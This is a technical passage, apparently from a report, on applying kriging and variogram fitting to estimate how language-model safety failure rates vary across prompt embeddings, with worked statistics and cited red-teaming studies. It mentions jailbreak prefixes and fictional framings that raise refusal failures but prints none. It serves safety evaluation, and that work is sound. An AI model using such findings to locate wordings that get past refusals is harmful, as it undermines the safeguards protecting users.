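Two prompts can be close in meaning and still produce very different behavior. "How do thieves hot-wire this car?" and "How do I stop thieves hot-wiring this car?" share a topic and most of their words, but a model might refuse only the first. Prompts that an embedding would place far apart can also produce similar behavior. For example, a fictional framing might cause failures on requests about unrelated subjects.

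The variance near a tested prompt may be too low if its neighbors behave differently. When distant prompts behave alike, the variance is higher than necessary, and the evaluator may test for something already known. Broadwater and Broadwater caution that their results, though encouraging, do not show that prompts with similar meanings always have similar probabilities of failure.

An evaluator who already has some test results can compare embeddings by how well distance predicts differences in outcome. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) chooses between embeddings this way, using up to 150 points picked to be far apart. These points cover the space well but include few close pairs, which kriging depends on most, so an evaluator using this method should add more of them.

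A learned transformation changes the distances between prompts. The simplest kind multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight. Suppose one coordinate represents topic and another represents fictional framing. Pair A differs by 0.6 in topic only, and pair B differs by 0.6 in topic and 0.1 in framing, so their distances are 0.60 and 0.61. If past results show that framing matters much more than topic, training might set the weights to 0.1 for topic and 5 for framing. The distances then become 0.06 and 0.50, so testing one prompt in pair A provides a lot of information about the other, much more than in pair B.

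Huang and colleagues use a small neural network instead of simple weights, and choose its parameters to make past evaluation results as probable as possible under the Gaussian process. *Semantic Distance Measurement based on Multi-Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) similarly trains a covariance function on labeled texts, so that texts with the same label are close together. Either method can place new prompts, because the transformation applies to any embedding.

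The transformation must be trained on past failures, and it learns only the distinctions that mattered in them. With a few hundred pass-or-fail results and 1,024 coordinates, it can easily fit chance patterns. It also can't separate two prompts with the same embedding. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Huang and colleagues' trained version was more accurate than the unmodified embeddings on seven of nine benchmarks and less accurate on the other two.

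### Which covariance functions remain valid

Evaluators often rescale embeddings to have length one, as Broadwater and Broadwater did. Every prompt then lies on the surface of a sphere, and there are three common ways to measure the distance between two prompts. If θ is the angle between their embeddings, these are

- the angle θ itself,
- the cosine distance c = 1 − cos θ,
- the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance r, where r² = 2 − 2 cos θ = 2c.

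All three distances rank pairs of prompts in the same order, so a prompt's nearest neighbor is the same under each. But they are not interchangeable in a covariance function, because a function that is valid for one distance may imply negative variances with another.

*Strictly and non-strictly positive definite functions on spheres* (Gneiting, 2013) reviews the conditions under which a covariance function is valid on a sphere. Euclidean distance is the simplest case, because points on a sphere are also points in ordinary space, and any function valid there remains valid on the sphere. This includes the whole *Matérn* family, whose parameter ν sets the smoothness. Setting ν to 1/2 gives the exponential model, and higher values describe failure rates that vary more smoothly. If distance is measured by the angle θ instead, the Matérn functions are valid only up to ν = 1/2.

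With cosine distance c, the exponential formula exp(−c/a) is valid in any number of dimensions, but it describes a much smoother field than it does with Euclidean distance r. Since c = r²/2, it equals exp(−r²/(2a)), which statisticians call the Gaussian covariance. Suppose the evaluator sets the range parameter in each model so that the correlation is 0.5 at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. At a distance of 0.1, the correlation is 0.87 in the exponential model and 0.97 in the Gaussian. One exact test at that distance leaves 24% of the variance in the exponential model and 5% in the Gaussian. An evaluator who puts cosine distance into a formula meant for Euclidean distance can therefore get a map that looks far more certain near the tests.

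The Matérn function with ν = 3/2, a common option in software, is not valid with cosine distance. Gneiting's condition for validity in every dimension is that the function has no negative coefficients when written as a sum of powers of cos θ. Here the function is (1 + c/a) exp(−c/a), and the coefficient of the nth power has the same sign as 1 + 1/a − n, which is negative for large n.

| Distance | Exponential formula | Matérn, ν = 3/2 |
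|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Valid | Valid |
| Angle | Valid | Not valid |
| Cosine | Valid, but equals the Gaussian model | Not valid |

The evaluator could also use the cosine similarity, cos θ, directly as the covariance. This is valid but assumes that the failure rate is a linear function of the embedding. *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) points out that such a covariance can represent only one peak, whereas the Gaussian covariance can represent several. A model may well have several separate regions of high failure. Under the linear assumption, 1,024 exact tests on prompts with linearly independent embeddings would also reduce the variance to zero everywhere in a 1,024-dimensional embedding.

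### How dimension multiplies the number of tests

Suppose a test provides useful information up to a distance h, and the prompts fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length L. Covering the cube takes about (L/h)^d tests, roughly one for each smaller cube with sides of length h. Halving h multiplies the number of tests by about 2^d.

| Dimensions | Increase in tests when the useful distance halves |
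|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 16 | 65,536 times |
| 1,024 | about 10^308 times |

If 100 tests were enough at first, the evaluator would now need 400 in two dimensions and about 6.5 million in sixteen. These counts are for predicting results for individual prompts throughout the space. Random sampling can still estimate the average failure rate R, with an error that depends on the number of tests, not the dimension.

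Distances also become less informative in high dimensions. *OCELOT* (2026), a species-distribution study using satellite embeddings, calculates that independent random unit vectors in 64 dimensions are about 1.41 apart on average. In 1,024 dimensions the average is almost the same, and about 95% of pairs are between 1.37 and 1.46 apart. If prompt embeddings were spread like this, nearly every prompt would be about equally far from every test. With an exponential model and a range parameter of 0.5, a test would reduce the variance at a prompt 1.41 away by less than 0.4%.

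The situation is usually better than this for real prompts, because they vary in fewer directions than random vectors do. The number of directions in which prompts vary is their *intrinsic dimension*, which an evaluator can estimate from how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a typical prompt increases the number of neighbors from 5 to 40, a factor of 2³, the intrinsic dimension there is about 3. *Data-informed Adaptation* refines this estimate using the distances from each point to its nearest neighbors.

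The intrinsic dimension depends on which prompts are measured. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) built sentences from templates with slots for different words, and found that the embeddings filled more dimensions as more slots varied together. A benchmark written from a few templates may therefore have a much lower intrinsic dimension than prompts from real use. Measuring dimension only on the benchmark could lead an evaluator to badly underestimate the number of tests that real use requires.

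### What a reduction can hide

A common way to reduce the number of dimensions is *principal component analysis*, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most and discards the rest. Huang and colleagues used it in one experiment to reduce each embedding to 16 numbers. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry* keeps enough directions to preserve at least 90% of the variation within each group of similar sentences.

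This variation is in the texts, not the failure rates. If most of it comes from topic, the analysis keeps differences in topic and may discard a small wording change that has a large effect on refusals.

For example, a request might have a failure rate of 2% on its own and 60% after a jailbreak prefix. If the reduction discards the directions that reflect the prefix, both prompts have the same position. If the evaluator then tests the plain request thoroughly and assumes there is no nugget, kriging predicts a 2% failure rate for the untested version with the prefix, with zero variance. A positive nugget would allow for such differences, but estimating it requires tests of several prompts at the same or nearly the same position. Hand-defined axes carry the same risk because they are also a severe reduction.

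A learned transformation can also reduce the number of dimensions, choosing them by their relation to past failures. This is a better criterion, although a new kind of failure may depend on a direction that never mattered before. An evaluator who needs fewer dimensions only to draw a picture can still calculate with all of them. Broadwater and Broadwater used two dimensions for display and all 1,024 for prediction.

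### Inputs that the prompt text leaves out

A model's response depends on more than the latest message. Deployed models usually also receive a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator. Broadwater and Broadwater embedded only the text of each prompt, so changing the system prompt did not move any prompt on their map. Yet adding a safety instruction reduced failures about tenfold. On the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B failed in 485 of 7,825 responses without the instruction and 46 of 7,825 with it.

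Earlier turns of a conversation matter too. A message such as "Yes, go on" could follow a recipe or instructions for a weapon, and its embedding alone would be the same in both cases. Embedding the whole conversation solves this unless the text is too long for the embedding model. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts automatically, used a model with a limit of 8,191 tokens (short pieces of text). On one task, 13 of the 96 prompts exceeded the limit, so the text beyond it was cut off and could not affect their positions.

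A model with tools may also read files or web pages whose contents are not in the prompt, and may take actions that a chatbot can't. Sampling temperature, another omitted input, affected the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B in Broadwater's tests. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) reports that even identical text can lead to different behavior when it is divided into different tokens.

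The simplest remedy is to hold these inputs fixed and treat the map as valid only for that configuration. To combine results from several configurations, the evaluator can give each its own mean and multiply the covariance between two prompts by a factor κ when their configurations differ. Suppose two prompts have a correlation of 0.9 under the same system prompt, and κ is 0.5. Measuring one exactly removes 81% of the other's variance if they share a system prompt, but only 20% if they don't. Estimating κ requires running some of the same prompts under both configurations.

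## Fitting the correlation model to pass-or-fail results

Coordinates give the distance between two prompts, but the evaluator has to estimate from the test results how much failure rates are likely to differ at that distance. Each prompt usually has only a handful of passes and failures, and when failures are rare, much of the apparent variation between prompts may be due to chance.

### From pairs of prompts to a fitted curve

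The standard procedure has six steps.

1. Calculate the observed failure rate p̂ of each tested prompt and the distance between every two prompts. With 200 prompts there are 19,900 pairs.
2. Sort the pairs by distance and divide them into bins. *SAGE*, which fits variograms to the accuracy of system prompts, uses 15 bins with equal numbers of pairs. For 200 prompts, that is about 1,327 pairs per bin.
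3. In each bin, average the squared differences (p̂ᵢ − p̂ⱼ)² and halve the result.
4. Fit a valid curve to these values by weighted least squares, for example the exponential variogram.
5. Read off the nugget g, the sill s and the range parameter a.
6. Draw a new list of prompts from the old one at random, with replacement, and repeat the calculation. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the curve is.

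The last step resamples prompts rather than pairs because each of the 200 prompts belongs to 199 pairs. One prompt with an unusual failure rate affects many squared differences, so resampling pairs would greatly understate the curve's uncertainty. Each resample also contains some prompts more than once. Two copies of a prompt form a pair with zero distance and zero difference, and a resample of 200 prompts has about 100 such pairs, all in the first bin. Unless the evaluator removes them, they lower the estimated nugget.

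When most prompts are far apart, the first equal-count bin covers a wide span of distances and averages over the steepest part of the curve. Narrower bins at short distances help, even if they hold fewer pairs.

An evaluator could also estimate the correlation at each distance directly, by comparing each result with the overall mean. *SAGE* avoids this because its prompts form clusters with different average accuracy, which can produce spurious negative correlations. The variogram is less sensitive to these differences because it compares results only with each other.

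### Fitting by likelihood

*Maximum likelihood* needs no bins. It assumes that the test results have a joint normal distribution and finds the covariance parameters that make the observed results most probable. For results y with mean m and covariance matrix K, which includes the sampling noise on its diagonal, the quantity to maximize is, apart from a constant,

−½ (y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log det K.

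The first term favors covariances large enough to explain the observed differences, and the second penalizes covariances larger than necessary. The method uses all pairs at once and accounts for their overlap.

Gossard, Bachoc and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kriging measure-valued data with sparse observations* that a binned variogram is hard to estimate at short distances when there are few observations, and that likelihood is the usual alternative. They also describe leave-one-out fitting, which chooses the parameters that best predict each result from all the others. If the predictions are judged by squared error, this method can't determine the sill, because doubling every covariance doubles the kriging variance but leaves the kriging weights and predictions unchanged. An evaluator who wants a variance map must therefore get the overall scale some other way.

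Giorgi, Diggle and colleagues (2018), in *Geostatistical methods for disease mapping and visualization*, advise using variograms only to explore data and check models, and likelihood or Bayesian methods for estimation. For prompts, it is still worth plotting the variogram first, because it shows how many pairs of prompts are close together and a likelihood estimate does not.

The fitted parameters are uncertain whatever the fitting method, and the kriging variance does not include this uncertainty. In *Measuring the Uncertainty in Kriging* (1994), Handcock predicted the elevation of a point on a hillside from 51 surveyed heights. The maximum likelihood model gave a 95% interval of 699 to 707 feet. Allowing for uncertainty about the covariance lowered the probability that this interval contained the true height to 73%, and widened the 95% interval to 694 to 713 feet.

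Giorgi and colleagues report that, in their experience, the difference between the two intervals is often negligible, because uncertainty about the field outweighs uncertainty about its parameters. Their main example had 1,334 malaria surveys. A few hundred prompts with mostly passing results contain much less information about the covariance, so an evaluator would be wise to calculate both.

### What pass-or-fail results do to the variogram

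With n responses to prompt i, the observed rate p̂ᵢ has a sampling variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Errors at different prompts are independent, so when the evaluator squares the difference between two prompts, their variances add. Halving gives

observed variogram = true variogram + average of p(1 − p)/n.

If close and distant pairs have similar failure rates, the extra term is the same at every distance, so it raises the whole curve without changing its shape. Suppose the mean failure rate is 0.10, the true nugget is 0.002, the sill is 0.010 and the range parameter is 0.3. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.10 − 0.10² − 0.010 = 0.08, so with ten responses per prompt the extra term is 0.08/10 = 0.008.

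| Distance | True variogram | Expected observed variogram |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0043 | 0.0123 |
| 0.3 | 0.0071 | 0.0151 |
| 0.6 | 0.0089 | 0.0169 |
| 1.2 | 0.0099 | 0.0179 |

The observed nugget is five times the true one. The kriging variance of an untested prompt should have a minimum of 0.002. That minimum rises to 0.010 if the evaluator treats the whole observed nugget as real variation between near-identical prompts, and drops to zero if the evaluator treats it all as sampling noise.

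The problem is worse when failures are rare. In the tests by Broadwater and Broadwater, Gemma 3n E4B answered each of 5,694 prompts five times and failed in 0.63% of responses. At that mean rate, the noise term can reach 0.0063 × 0.9937 / 5 = 0.00125. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, more than five times the mean failure rate.

The noise reaches that maximum only if every prompt has the same failure rate, and the rates clearly differed. With equal rates, about 177 prompts would have failed at least once in five responses, and about 3,490 would have in 150 responses. Broadwater and Broadwater found 84 and 290. The failures came from a few prompts, which on average failed in about 12% of the 150 responses. These counts imply a true variance between prompts of at least 0.0007, so the noise at five responses is at most 0.0011. Real differences between prompts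 may therefore be about as large as the noise in the five-response data. We can't tell from the counts whether the prompts that fail lie close together.

The evaluator can correct the variogram by estimating the noise from the repeated responses and subtracting it. For each prompt, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p)/n. A prompt with one failure in five responses gives 0.2 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.04, and a prompt with no failures gives zero. The evaluator averages these estimates over all prompts and subtracts the result from the variogram. With one response per prompt, the formula divides zero by zero, so the noise can't be estimated this way.

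Epidemiologists developed a similar correction for disease rates. *From Natural Resources Evaluation to Spatial Epidemiology* (Goovaerts, 2020) credits it to Christian Lajaunie and describes applying it to cancer deaths in 295 counties of the northeastern United States. It produced negative variogram values, which a true variogram can't have. According to simulations, this happens when the errors don't vary as a binomial distribution predicts. Chance can also produce negative values when the true variogram is small, because the estimated noise may exceed the observed value. Replacing each negative value with zero would bias the curve upward, so it's better to fit the curve to all bins together, with the noise as a fixed addition and the nugget restricted to zero or more.

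Goovaerts first worked around the problem by giving more weight to counties with larger populations. This has no effect if every prompt has the same number of responses. A later method treats deaths as Poisson counts, with noise equal to the mean rate divided by n. This suits cancer deaths, which are rare in every county. The Poisson method overstates the noise when a few prompts fail often, because the results of a prompt that always fails do not vary.

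### Separating chance from the effect of wording

A nugget that remains after the noise correction may reflect real differences between near-identical prompts. Measuring these differences requires both repeated responses to the same prompt and responses to paraphrases of it. Repeated responses differ only by chance, so subtracting the variation expected from them from the variation between paraphrases gives the effect of wording.

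With only one response per prompt, an evaluator can't tell the two causes apart. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that such tests can overestimate the effect of prompts, because the analysis attributes random variation to them. An evaluator who collects repeated responses but doesn't test paraphrases knows the noise, but still has to extrapolate the curve from the closest pair of tested prompts down to zero distance.

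*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the random variation in results among items, prompt wordings and repeated runs. Averaging over more of one of these reduces only the variation from that source, so a hundred responses to one wording don't show how the model responds to other wordings. The paraphrases must also measure the same thing, with the same task, inserted content and answer format. A paraphrase of a harmful request is therefore a different request if it asks for more dangerous detail.

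The calculation is an analysis of variance with wordings nested within requests, the structure that *Brittlebench* (2026) uses for altered benchmark questions. Let σ_w² be the variance between the true failure rates of different wordings of a request. With n responses to each wording, the variance between the observed rates within a request has an expected value of

σ_w² + average of p(1 − p)/n.

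Subtracting the noise leaves σ_w², the variogram's value at the distance between paraphrases. It is a good estimate of the nugget if that distance is very short.

### A nested test design

Suppose an evaluator can collect at most 6,000 responses. With five responses per prompt, the broadest design would cover 1,200 unrelated requests. The following design instead uses half of the responses to measure noise and the effect of wording.

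| Part of the design | Prompts | Responses to each | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Versions of 100 of these requests with one detail changed | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 50 further requests, each in three wordings | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |

The unrelated requests determine the sill and the long-distance part of the curve. The versions with one changed detail show how the correlation starts to fall at short distances, and the paraphrases determine the nugget.

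In the earlier example, where p(1 − p) averages 0.08 and σ_w² is 0.002, the design would estimate σ_w² with a standard error of about 0.0009. This assumes normally distributed differences, and the real error would be larger for skewed failure rates. Dividing the same 3,000 responses among 200 requests in three wordings, with five responses each, would raise the standard error to about 0.0013 because each wording's measured failure rate would be noisier. The best number of responses per wording is roughly the average of p(1 − p) divided by σ_w², which is 40 here. But using 40 would limit the design to 25 requests and improve the precision very little.

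*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) gives a similar rule of thumb, that simple estimates of the variances are reasonably stable when most wordings have at least 20 to 30 responses. With fewer, the paper recommends *partial pooling*, which estimates all the rates in one model and pulls the least certain ones towards the average.

Three wordings would be too few if the evaluator used only one request. In a tutorial with simulated ratings, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimates the variance between four prompts at 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. In the nested design, each of the 50 requests provides two independent comparisons between wordings, for a total of 100.

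The drawback is that the design covers only 550 unrelated requests instead of 1,200, so a region with 1% of the target distribution gets five or six of them on average instead of twelve. For a region with 0.2%, the chance of getting none rises from 9% to 33%.

Work on spatial surveys supports giving up some breadth. *Inhibitory geostatistical designs for spatial prediction taking account of uncertain covariance structure* (2016) compares designs in simulations that use the same data to fit the covariance and make predictions. The best designs included 10% to 30% close pairs, although the benefit was clear only when the nugget was relatively large. In the design above, 200 of the 750 prompts, or 27%, are close companions of another prompt. The simulations were of surveys on a map, so this share is only a starting point for prompt space.

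If failures are as rare as Gemma's, 50 randomly chosen requests would include too few of them. Only 5% of prompts failed at all in 150 responses, so perhaps two or three of the 50 would show any difference between wordings. The evaluator could instead test the unrelated requests first, write paraphrases of every one that failed, and fill the rest of the 50 with requests that passed. The estimate of σ_w² must then weight the failed and passed groups by their shares of all requests.

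A prompt chosen because the model failed on it also needs fresh responses, since its first results probably overstate its failure rate. Of the 84 prompts on which Gemma failed in five responses, eight produced no failures in Broadwater and Broadwater's separate run of 150.

### Normal noise on raw rates

The simplest model applies kriging directly to the observed failure rates and treats the sampling errors as normally distributed. It is fast and works well with many responses and moderate failure rates, but its uncertainty estimates are misleading when there are few failures.

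If every response passes, the observed failure rates are all zero, and so are the variogram and the estimated noise. The fitted model then predicts a zero failure rate everywhere, with zero variance. Fixing the noise at a positive value doesn't help, because the likelihood is still highest when the field has no variance.

A few failures remove the zeros, but the underlying problem remains. At Gemma's mean rate, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so a prompt with five passes would get a 95% interval reaching only about 7%, even without data from neighboring prompts. Five passes alone are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. Knowing that most prompts rarely fail justifies an upper limit below 45% for a typical prompt. But the normal distribution assigns almost no probability to the occasional prompt with a high failure rate, which a safety evaluation is meant to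 find.

### A latent field behind the failure rates

Disease surveys face the same difficulty. Health workers visit scattered villages, test some people in each and count the positive results. The standard model, which Diggle and Giorgi (2015), in *Model-Based Geostatistics for Prevalence Mapping in Low-Resource Settings*, describe, applies the random field to a transformed rate. For prompts, its simplest form is

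log[p(x) / (1 − p(x))] = β + S(x) + Z(x).

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of failure, which can take any value while p(x) stays between zero and one. The constant β sets the typical level, and S(x) is a Gaussian process that varies smoothly with distance. Z(x) is independent at every prompt and represents real short-distance variation, such as the effect of wording. The model has no separate term for sampling noise because it treats the number of failures as a binomial count with probability p(x).

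With β = −5, a typical prompt has a failure rate of 0.67%. Raising S(x) by 2 increases the rate to 4.7%, and lowering it by 2 reduces the rate to 0.09%. The same uncertainty about the log-odds therefore means much more uncertainty about the failure rate where failures are common. The variance of the failure rate under this model depends on the test results, unlike the variance in ordinary kriging with fixed noise.

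Passes also provide less information when failures are rare. When the failure rate is near p, n responses provide about n p(1 − p) units of information about its log-odds, where information is one divided by variance. Suppose the log-odds at a prompt has a prior variance of 4. Five responses reduce that variance to about 3.5 if the failure rate is near 0.67%, but to about 0.7 if it is near 50%. The map therefore correctly still shows high uncertainty after a handful of passes.

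A *probit* link replaces the log-odds with a score on a normal scale. Under this model, each response has a hidden score and fails if that score is above a threshold. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) shows that we can't estimate how much the hidden scores vary between individual cases from pass-or-fail data, because stretching the whole scale doesn't change the results. Software therefore fixes that variance, usually at one. With only one response per prompt, we can't estimate the variance of Z(x) either, because a model with more wording variation and proportionally larger S(x) and β gives the same probabilities. Estimating it requires repeated responses to the same prompt.

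Fitting a latent field is harder than fitting a Gaussian model to raw rates, because the likelihood has no exact formula. Evaluators can approximate it by simulation. Faster approximations exist, but they may fail on pass-or-fail data. Giorgi and colleagues cite studies in which the Laplace approximation became less accurate as the number of trials fell, and in which INLA, a widely used extension of it, performed poorly on binary outcomes.

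Another shortcut converts each count y of failures in n trials to an empirical log-odds, log[(y + 0.5) / (n − y + 0.5)], and treats the result as normally distributed. *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (2015) cites earlier work that found this reliable with at least 100 trials per location and rates between 10% and 90%. For a prompt that passes all five of its trials, the formula gives a value equivalent to a failure rate of 8.3%, which is thirteen times Gemma's mean failure rate.

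When nearly all results are passes, a uniformly low failure rate may fit the data as well as an even lower typical rate with a few high peaks. Repeated failures on the same prompts favor peaks. If there are no failures, the likelihood keeps rising as β falls, so β has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. A Bayesian model gives a finite estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the priors for β and the variance of S(x). The evaluator should report how the results change under other reasonable priors.

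The advantage that Huang and colleagues often found for normal noise was in estimating average error rates, not the rates of individual prompts.

### Indicator kriging

*Indicator kriging* assigns each prompt a 1 if its failure rate is above some threshold and a 0 otherwise. It applies the usual kriging equations to these values and treats the prediction at an untested prompt as the probability that its failure rate is above the threshold. In each distance bin, the variogram is half the share of pairs with different values. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1 and then need correcting.

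The main weakness of using indicators here is that the evaluator doesn't know their values, because five responses are too few to tell whether a prompt's failure rate is above 1%. The evaluator could instead set the indicator to 1 if any response failed, but then its value would depend on the number of responses. For Gemma, 1.5% of prompts would have a value of 1 after five responses, and 5.1% would after 150.

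When nearly all results are passes, the estimated correlation depends on very few prompts. A 1.5% failure rate on 500 prompts gives about seven failures, which form 21 pairs. The evidence on whether failures cluster comes almost entirely from the distances within those pairs, and one extra failure could change the fitted curve considerably.

### When the data do not identify a range

The fitted range parameter means little under any of these models if the variogram is flat at every tested distance. Failure rates may be uncorrelated, or the correlation may fade within a distance shorter than that between the closest pair, and only testing closer pairs can distinguish the two cases.

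The curve may also still be rising at the largest tested distance. When d is much smaller than a, the exponential variogram is close to the straight line g + (s − g)d/a, so the data determine only the ratio of s − g to a. With no nugget, a sill of 0.01 and a range parameter of 1 give a variogram value of 0.0018 at a distance of 0.2. Doubling both gives 0.0019. Predictions close to the tests would be nearly the same, but far from them the model with the doubled values has twice the variance.

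Giorgi and colleagues describe a test for whether there is any correlation to model. The evaluator keeps the prompts in place, shuffles the results among them and recalculates the variogram. Repeating this many times gives a band where the variogram would usually lie if position made no difference. An observed variogram outside the band is evidence of correlation. The evaluator should include only one wording of each request, because paraphrases could produce a positive result on their own. With seven failing prompts, a variogram inside the band is weak evidence that correlation is absent.

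A Gaussian model fitted by likelihood still returns an estimate of the range parameter in these cases, and it may be extreme. For example, with no nugget, a noise-free test at a distance of 0.2 from an untested prompt removes 2% of the variance at that prompt if the range parameter is 0.1, 45% if it is 0.5, and 82% if it is 2. If the data are compatible with all three values, the coverage map depends mostly on which one the software happens to return. Indicator kriging has the same problem.

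In a Bayesian latent model, a correlation range that the data can't identify keeps its prior distribution. *Modernising the Design and Analysis of Prevalence Surveys for Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2023) describes geostatistical models as allowing for spatial correlation without imposing it. That holds only if the prior gives enough weight to very short ranges and to a field with no variance. Diggle and Giorgi argue that sparse data justify relying more on a model, which is reasonable when knowledge of a disease supports the model's assumptions. Evaluators know much less about how failure rates vary with distance between prompts.

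The choice of range matters in a sparse safety evaluation. In *Fréchet Kriging for Metric Space-Valued Spatial Data*, Okano, Kurisu and Müller (2026) prove that under certain conditions the prediction error shrinks to zero even with the wrong variogram, as observations fill the space ever more densely. A sparse evaluation is far from that situation, and the theorem doesn't make the stated variance correct. An evaluator who can't identify the range should draw the map for several ranges that the data allow and, until closer pairs are available, use the shortest to decide which regions the tests cover.

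## Whether failure rates vary smoothly between prompts

Searches of the preprint literature found no published variogram of safety failure rates for any language model, so evaluators have to judge smoothness from studies of related quantities. These studies bear on two separate properties, and a model can have both. Failure rates may follow regional trends, so that the model fails about equally often on requests about related subjects. They may also jump locally, so that the model fails at very different rates on two wordings of the same request.

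### Variograms of task accuracy

The closest published measurement is in *SAGE*. Its variograms describe how the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, changed with the system prompt on three tasks. In Formula, the model translates descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions. In FiNER, it classifies financial terms, and in AppWorld it completes multi-step jobs in simulated apps. Exponential curves fitted against cosine distance gave these results:

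| Task | System prompts | Range parameter | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

An exponential correlation is still 0.37 at a distance equal to the range parameter, although the paper describes this as the distance at which accuracy becomes effectively uncorrelated. On FiNER, even two prompts with unrelated embeddings, at a distance of 1, would have a correlation of 0.22.

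So a language model's performance can vary smoothly with the meaning of its instructions. An evaluator shouldn't borrow a range parameter from another study, because the same model, embedding and fitting procedure gave ranges that differ almost fourfold between tasks. Leaving out the prompts that were too long for the embedding model changed the range on FiNER only from 0.66 to 0.64, so those prompts don't explain why it is long.

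These variograms show how accuracy varies between system prompts, not how safety varies between users' requests. Each system prompt's accuracy is averaged over 90 to 1,000 training examples, so sharp changes on single examples largely cancel out. A map of failure rates for individual requests would not have this averaging.

The choice of prompts may also have made accuracy look smoother than it is. An automatic optimizer wrote them, keeping the two most accurate at each step and using those two to produce the next ones. Prompts from late in a run therefore tend to be both accurate and similar to one another, which by itself creates some correlation between distance and accuracy.

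The correlations in the table leave out the nugget, which the paper does not list. If the nugget made up half of the sill and consisted of real differences between near-identical prompts, the correlation at a distance of 0.1 on Formula would be 0.28 instead of 0.56. The paper gives bootstrap intervals for the height of the curve at each distance, which don't directly show how uncertain the range parameters are. AppWorld has 58 prompts, which give only about 110 pairs in each distance bin.

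### Failures among neighboring requests

Broadwater and Broadwater tested safety directly, collecting five responses and then a separate 150 for each of 5,694 prompts. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B passed all five times, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the 150. For Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) did. If failure rates vary smoothly, these prompts should tend to lie near prompts that failed in the first five responses.

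To check whether failure rates vary smoothly between prompts, they found each prompt's 20 nearest neighbors by embedding and calculated what share of those neighbors had failed in the first five responses. They then ranked the prompts without early failures by this share. In the top tenth of the ranking, 37.1% of Qwen's prompts and 7.0% of Gemma's had hidden failures, 2.31 and 1.82 times the average. The neighbors never included a prompt with the same underlying intent, so the result can't be explained by paraphrases of one request and is evidence of a regional trend across different requests.

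The trend accounts for a minority of the hidden failures. The main statistical model, which combined embeddings with simple text features, placed only 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's in the tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest. Adding the benchmark's category labels and information about neighbors raised Gemma's figure to 20.6%. A perfect ranking would have placed 100% of Gemma's hidden failures in the top tenth, but only 62% of Qwen's, because Qwen had 790 hidden failures and the top tenth holds 493 prompts. Among the remaining nine-tenths of prompts, 13.3% of Qwen's and 3.4% of Gemma's had hidden failures, only slightly below the overall averages of 16.0% and 3.8%.

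An evaluator can't convert these figures into a correlation for the variogram. The comparison may understate the trend because it leaves out every prompt that failed early, and those prompts account for much of the variation in failure rates. The longer run also misses some prompts that can fail, since a prompt with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 47% chance of passing all 150 times.

Part of the trend may reflect prompt length rather than meaning. For Gemma, picking the longest prompts found 1.64 times as many hidden failures as picking at random, close to the 1.82 for neighbors. But for Qwen, the longest prompts had fewer hidden failures than average. The result is also much less certain on StrongREJECT, a smaller benchmark. Without a safety instruction, the top tenth contained 3 of Qwen's 21 hidden failures, which could easily be chance.

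The automated judge is another source of doubt, because a human passed about one in five of the responses it had marked as failures. With 150 responses per prompt, a judge that wrongly failed one safe response in 1,000 would make 14% of perfectly safe prompts appear to have a hidden failure. Gemma's low rate of hidden failures rules out errors that common across all prompts, but errors could still be concentrated on certain subjects. Neighboring prompts would then share them, and failure rates would look smoother than they are.

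Small changes to a judge's instructions can greatly change the measured rate of harmful responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared twelve versions of the instructions given to one judge model. The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the tested models, most of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure.

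Differences between subjects also appear in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which used other prompts and judges. The study collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four small open models, at four temperatures. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm.

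Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, and the analysis was exploratory. Instability also differs from failure rate, since a prompt that always fails is perfectly stable. But the copyright requests also had the highest rate of full compliance, at 45.9%. A general text embedding would probably group many of these requests together, and an evaluator who noticed the difference could give them their own mean.

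### How much of the variation lies between requests

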